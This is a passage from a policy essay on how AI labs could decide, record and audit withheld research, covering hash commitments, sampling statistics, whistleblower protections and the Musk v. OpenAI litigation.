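A manager might instead object that the study is weak, and could be right, because companies that buy the software may have been planning to cut jobs anyway. The lab can ask an outside economist to check the analysis before March 31 and publish any remaining criticism beside the paper. It can't hold the paper until every critic is satisfied, since managers could always find another critic.

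The table gives the outcome for each paper.

| | Interpretability method | Dangerous-task test | Jobs study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Publish the tracing method on March 15, 2027 | Publish the main paper on March 31, 2027 | Publish the study by March 31, 2027 |
| Part withheld | Procedure for skipping examples, code and cost figures | Prompts that defeat safeguards; list of difficult steps | Customers' names |
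| Deadline | Reconsider by September 15, 2027 | Prompts: June 8, 2027; steps: March 10, 2028 | None, because no finding is missing |
| Register entry | "Commercial. Training procedure cut from an interpretability paper. Decided March 15." | "Safety: biological weapons. Paper held for repair; prompts and task details held longer. Decided March 10." | "Confidentiality. Customer names removed at reviewer's request. No results changed." |

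If managers had stopped the jobs study in January, after seeing its early results, clause 1 would not have applied because there would have been no finished draft. Clause 10 would still have required the lab to record the order to stop and the reason for it. The clause would also cover an instruction like the one The Information reported at OpenAI, to avoid mathematics that might break encryption, which a lab should find easy to justify in writing.

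### Objections

Most papers carry little risk, and Partnership on AI suggested clearing those quickly. If a lab produces 300 papers a year, clears 270 of them in two days each and takes the full 30 days for each of the rest, the average delay is just under five days. Short delays matter because researchers may fear that a rival will publish first, and Partnership on AI acknowledged that a review process could move too slowly for AI research and make researchers resent it.

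The delay will still hurt the few authors whose papers are held for a month or longer. Publishing a dated hash would help them prove they had the result first. A team that has identified sensitive results at the start of a project can also put them in a separate appendix, so the rest of the paper won't have to wait.

A closed list will certainly miss new dangers, but the 60-day hold in clause 2 gives a lab time to deal with one it didn't foresee. The lab must then either add the danger to its published list, with a description of the harm, or release the paper. The description can be broad enough to avoid giving away the discovery. For example, the lab could list "attacks on systems that control electricity supplies" without revealing which system was weak.

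A lab could abuse this power by adding a category such as "harm to public trust in AI". But it would have to add the category publicly while withholding a paper under it, and critics could reasonably guess why. Requiring the outside panel to approve new categories would further protect against abuse, but would make adding them somewhat slower.

The hardest objection is that strict rules will discourage labs from promising anything. A large company can refuse a voluntary commitment, as Meta did with the European code. A lab's lawyers may well prefer a vague statement about openness to ten clauses that its own employees can use to hold it to its promise.

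Some labs would probably refuse a narrow rule, but the public would lose little if the alternative was a promise that fits any conduct. The separate commercial exception should also make the rule more acceptable, because it lets a lab keep its most valuable methods secret. Common standards could help too, because a lab would have less reason to fear that its rivals were promising less. Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers, who were split between open publication, review before publication and sharing within trusted groups. But they largely agreed that if the field was going to restrict research, labs should follow the same norms.

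A cautious lab could begin with a one-year trial that covers only its research on safety and on AI's social effects. The public most needs these findings, and they seldom contain valuable trade secrets. Project Zero also tests changes to its policy through public trials. If the lab later changes the rule, the new version should apply only to drafts that authors submit after the announcement, so managers can't rewrite the rule to stop a paper already under review.

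## How can outsiders check decisions about work they cannot see?

An outsider can check whether a lab follows a rule like this without reading everything the lab has withheld. The audit has four steps:

1. The lab lists every decision in its withholding register and publishes a hash of each withheld paper.
2. A reviewer with permission to read the papers decides a random sample of the cases again.
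3. The auditor looks for work that should have been in the register but isn't.
4. The lab publishes figures on its holds each year, and the auditor publishes any disagreement with them.

### What goes in the register

Readers need enough public detail to notice a missed deadline or a sudden rise in holds, and the auditor needs enough information to make the decision again.

| Field | Public register | Auditor's copy |
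|---|---|---|
| Identity | Entry number and hash | Title, authors and full text |
| Subject | Broad field, such as "biology" | The specific result |
| Ground | One ground for each item | The reviewer's account of the harm, and the authors' reply |
| Part withheld | Paper, method, code or data | A copy with every cut marked |
| Decision | Date and the decision-maker's role | Names, and messages from anyone who asked for the hold |
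| End | Release condition and any extensions | Evidence about repairs and rediscovery |
| The lab's own use | Whether the lab uses the withheld method | Where, and since when |

The messages matter because a manager's real reason may not be on the form.

A lab could also quietly delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, it can publish the register every month and include a hash of the previous version. Anyone who kept an old copy could then show that the lab had altered the register.

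### What a hash can and cannot prove

A hash lets a lab commit to a text without revealing it, as Anthropic does with the software flaws in its ledger. The company uses a standard method, SHA-3-512, according to a copy of its note in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*. The method turns a file of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

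For a withheld paper, the procedure would be:

1. The lab adds a long random string to the finished file and stores the result.
2. It computes the hash and posts it on a site that records the date and that the lab doesn't control.
3. The auditor receives the file in private, recomputes the hash and confirms that it matches the public entry.
4. When the lab releases the paper, it publishes the random string too, and anyone can repeat the check.

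The random string stops an attacker from guessing the hashed text. Suppose a lab hashed a one-line note naming the encryption algorithm it had broken, without adding a random string. An attacker could hash the same line with the name of every common algorithm and see which result matched. Short register entries need this protection, though nobody could guess a whole paper this way.

The third step is the most useful for an audit because it stops the lab from showing the auditor a more alarming paper than the one it withheld.

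A hash proves only that a particular file existed by the date someone posted it. The research in the file could be wrong, harmless or copied from someone else. The lab could also have hashed a weak early draft and kept the better one out of the register. And a lab that posts hashes of ten contradictory forecasts can later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the lab should have to account for every hash it has posted, including those it would prefer not to reveal.

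### Deciding a random sample again

Suppose a lab has withheld 60 papers, and an auditor has time to examine 20. The lab first publishes a hash of the complete register, so it can't change the register afterwards. The auditor then picks 20 entries using a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of the next national lottery.

A cleared reviewer, someone with permission to read the withheld work, reads each paper and applies the lab's published rule. The reviewer should write down a decision before seeing the lab's reasons, since a confident account of the danger is hard to ignore. Including a few drafts that the lab has approved but not yet published would also help, because the reviewer then can't assume that every paper was withheld. The reviewer may discover that one of these drafts is dangerous to release.

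Suppose the reviewer finds that the lab was right to withhold all 20. Some of the other 40 papers could still be wrongly withheld. To find out how many, assume that there were seven such papers among the 60. The sample would have missed all of them only if all seven were among the 40 papers the auditor didn't draw. The chance of that is:

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 × 35/55 × 34/54 = 4.8%

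If six papers were wrongly withheld, the last fraction drops out and the chance of a clean sample is 7.7%. Auditors usually rule out a number if it would make the chance of a clean sample less than 5%. They can therefore rule out seven or more but not six, and say with 95% confidence that the lab wrongly withheld at most six of the 60 papers, or 10%.

The table shows the limit for other sample sizes, if the reviewer finds no mistakes.

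| Papers examined, out of 60 | Most that could be wrongly withheld (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 |

Six is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. If the reviewer finds one mistake among the 20, the limit rises to 11. If a lab withheld 600 papers and a sample of 20 contained no mistakes, there could still be as many as 82 mistakes among the 600, so an auditor has to read more papers when a lab withholds more.

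The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every mistake. If the reviewer recognizes only 70% of them, the audit could rule out 11 or more wrongly withheld papers, but not ten. Two reviewers working separately would give the auditor some idea of how often reviewers miss mistakes, because a single reviewer is least reliable on the papers they disagree about.

How a sample was chosen often matters more than its size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe software flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. A random sample of 198 would be enough to estimate a percentage among thousands of flaws to within about seven points, but even a much larger sample would prove little if the company picked which flaws to include.

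An auditor may also want to choose some papers to examine, such as every paper held for more than a year. This is worthwhile, but the auditor has to leave those papers out of the calculation because they weren't drawn at random.

### Figures to publish each year

Most readers will never see an audit file, so the lab should publish five statistics each year. Suppose it finishes 300 papers and withholds all or part of 60.

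| Figure | How it can mislead | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share withheld | The lab can add 100 trivial notes to its published work and cut the share from 20% to 15% | Separate shares for technical methods, safety findings and studies of AI's effects |
| Grounds | The lab can label a commercial hold as safety | How often the auditor disagreed with the label |
| Median delay | The lab can count only the holds that have ended | The median for all holds, including current ones |
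| Share later released | The lab can release papers only after others have published the same results | Results for each year's holds, with the number that others published first |
| Share overturned | Authors may be afraid to appeal, or the lab may give way just before it loses | Separate results for appeals and for the random sample |

The median delay is the easiest figure to get wrong by accident. If 25 of the 60 holds ended after two months and the other 35 have already lasted over a year, a lab that counts only completed holds will report a median of two months, when the median for all 60 is more than a year.

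The share of decisions overturned needs to be reported separately for appeals and for a random sample. People appeal the decisions that look worst to them, as they do with US classification, so appealed decisions are not representative. A random sample avoids this problem, but it may miss a single indefensible decision to withhold a paper that an angry author would have reported.

None of the figures has a correct value. A lab that studies pathogens should probably withhold more than one that studies translation, and a manager who rewards reviewers for withholding a small share of papers may lead them to approve a dangerous one. The figures are more useful for tracking one lab over time. If the share withheld doubles in a year when the lab's research hardly changed, the auditor has reason to examine that year's decisions.

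### Work that never reaches the register

Research that a lab stopped early or never began is the hardest to audit. A manager who dislikes where a study is heading can move its researchers to another project, so the lab never has a finished paper to withhold. The draft rule requires the lab to record an order to stop a study, but a manager who wants to hide the order won't record it.

An auditor can look for unpublished studies in records that the lab keeps for other reasons. Budgets, computing allocations, team plans and requests for data show that a project existed. The auditor can draw a random sample of projects from these records and ask what happened to each. Most will have continued, produced a paper or failed for ordinary scientific reasons. For the rest, the auditor should speak to the researchers as well as the manager.

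Comparing two lists of a lab's projects gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose computing records contain 80 projects, and staff separately name 50 in confidence, of which 40 are also in the records. The records therefore include 80% of the projects staff named. If they include the same share of all projects, the lab had about 100. The two lists together contain 90, so about ten are missing from both.

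This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that a project missing from one list is no more likely than any other project to be missing from the second. For example, a proposal that a manager rejected over lunch used no computing, and few people would know to mention it.

A lab's register can also leave out some of its findings for innocent reasons. At one point, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate software flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six. It said human review was the slowest step. The company publishes both numbers, so readers can see the size of the backlog. A lab could do the same for drafts waiting for a decision.

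When researchers don't propose a project because they expect a refusal, the only evidence is what they say. They could report in a confidential survey whether anyone has discouraged them from studying or publishing something for a reason other than its quality or danger. An outsider should run the survey and combine the answers from small teams so that managers can't identify anyone.

Researchers who don't trust even an outsider with their answers can use a coin. Each person tosses one in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person has had a study stopped. If 120 of 200 researchers say "yes", about 100 of those answers came from heads. The other 20 came from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of the researchers have had a study stopped. The coin tosses make this estimate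 less precise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%, but that is enough to show that a lab with no stopped studies in its register has probably left some out.

### Protection for people who report

A survey can show that a problem exists, but an auditor usually needs someone to point to a particular study. The law protects that person less than one might expect.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act probably wouldn't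 protect an economist who reported that a manager had stopped their study of job losses, because the economist's job isn't a safety role and unemployment isn't a catastrophic risk under the act.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in any role, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Breaking a voluntary promise to publish is not by itself illegal. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar limit. It lets someone give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not send a withheld paper to a newspaper.

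The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, under the Act's timetable. It too leaves out reports that a lab broke a promise the Act doesn't require.

A lab that wants an effective audit therefore has to fill the gap in its own contracts. It can promise that current and former employees may tell the auditor about any hold, requested cut or stopped study, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. It should also promise not to cancel their shares for doing so, since the shares may be worth far more than their salary. A promise in an employment contract is much better than one in a staff handbook because the employee can go to court over it.

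Letting researchers take complaints about an unpublished paper to someone cleared to read it doesn't have to make leaks more likely, because they then have less reason to give the paper to someone who isn't cleared.

### Who can do the audit

The auditor has to understand the research, be independent of the lab and be able to keep a secret. Few people meet all three requirements. The people who know most about AI often own shares in a lab, have worked for one or hope to.

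Oversight by a company's own directors is not a substitute for outside review. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay model releases. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, acknowledged this but pointed out that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there was no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. Kolter was also the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't sit on the company's board. Even conscientious directors who sit on both boards would be reviewing decisions for which they share responsibility.

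An auditor that depends on a yearly contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the lab that pays it. METR took no money from Anthropic, but reading 20 technical papers every year is a lot of unpaid work. The lab could pay three years' fees in advance to a university or foundation, which would choose the auditor. The lab would not be able to reclaim the money if it disliked the findings. The auditor should sell the lab no other services, and its reviewers should agree not to work for the lab for a year or two afterwards.

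Reading some papers may also require a government security clearance, especially if US officials tighten control over cryptography research. The auditor might then need an agency's permission to disclose a disagreement with the lab. One way around this is to agree on the form of the public statement before anyone reads secret material. The statement could give only the number of papers examined, the number of disagreements and the lab's recorded reason for each disputed hold, such as "We examined 20 holds and disagreed with three, all recorded as safety." Officials would find it hard to argue that such a statement endangers anyone.

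The auditor needs a right to publish this statement without the lab's approval. Outside evaluators working in AI companies now have some rights of this kind, though the companies can still redact their reports. The lab should be able to remove only details that are dangerous in themselves, never counts or conclusions. If the lab refuses to show the auditor a paper in the sample, the auditor should count that paper as wrongly withheld. Otherwise the lab could improve its result by hiding its worst decisions.

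An auditor who thinks a paper is harmless still shouldn't publish it on their own, because they may be wrong too. The draft rule's appeal panel could decide the case within 30 days.

### What the courts decided in *Musk v. OpenAI*

If an audit finds that a lab has broken its promise, someone has to be able to act on the finding. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce its founding promises in court. In August 2024 he sued the company and two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

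Musk's main argument was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular purpose. He said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence for such terms uncertain. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she refused to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business before the trial. Musk had produced emails about the founders' charitable aims, but "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". She called whether there was a trust "a toss-up". But she took OpenAI's certificate of incorporation seriously as a statement of its charitable purposes,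 and quoted its sentence about seeking to open source technology "when applicable". She wrote that if a trust existed and a transfer to a for-profit company threatened those purposes, the public would benefit from an order to stop the transfer.

At the trial in spring 2026, Musk testified that Altman had assured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI was committed to being open-sourced, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both statements could be true, because a commitment to open source "when applicable" is not a promise to release everything, and nobody had written down which work it covered.

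According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), the judge told the jury that a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but money for a hospital's research on a particular disease can. She also told jurors that Musk had three years to sue over the alleged trust, and that he was too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 5, 2021 that he had a claim.

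On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Savitt nevertheless called the result "substantive", while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, correctly stressed that there was no finding on the charitable trust, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) noted.

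The case therefore left open whether a lab must keep a promise of openness, but it shows how hard such a promise is to enforce when the terms are scattered across old emails. A donor who wants research published should put that in the gift agreement, define the exception, and set a date for each duty.

If a lab kept a public register, an entry would give people who could sue a dated record of the hold, but it would probably also start the time limit for suing, because they could no longer say that they hadn't known. Most readers of AI research couldn't sue. The judge let Musk's trust claim against OpenAI proceed because he was a donor. She rejected a separate claim of self-dealing because he was no longer a member, director or officer of OpenAI and the state attorney general hadn't authorized him to bring it.

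The lawsuit did uncover a private note from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". A court can order people to produce a founder's private notes, which an outside audit of decisions on papers would be unlikely to find.

### Other ways to enforce a promise

State attorneys general can hold a charity to its purposes without being donors. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure after it accepted 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission and adopt its Charter as the principles for carrying out that mission.

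This helps openness less than it seems to, because OpenAI predicts in the Charter that it will publish less of its research. Withheld research was not among the eight topics the coalition suggested for the company's first report. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to include the five annual figures, which would take little work and wouldn't require anyone to settle what the Charter means.

A law can also make a company's own policy enforceable. Under SB 53, OpenAI risks penalties if it fails to follow its published framework for managing catastrophic risk. But in May 2026 the company issued a separate framework for this purpose, which Not For Private Gain considered narrower and weaker than the existing one. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the newer one it "may" seek their input. If legislators made publication promises enforceable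 in the same way, labs would probably rewrite them first. Legislators could prevent some of this by specifying the minimum that a promise must contain, such as a closed list of grounds for withholding research and an end date for every hold.

Laws against deception cover only some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for misleading consumers only if the statement would affect their choices, and few people choose a chatbot for its maker's publication policy. Investors can sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares, but they are unlikely to complain that a company kept a profitable method secret.

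Contracts are more promising because a lab can decide in advance who may enforce them. A foundation that funds a project can require publication by a certain date and ask for its money back if the lab misses that date. A lab can also write authors' right to publish into their employment contracts, including what happens when a reviewer misses the 30-day deadline. The authors know that the paper exists, when the deadline passed and what the lab told them, so they wouldn't have to spend years proving these facts from other people's emails.
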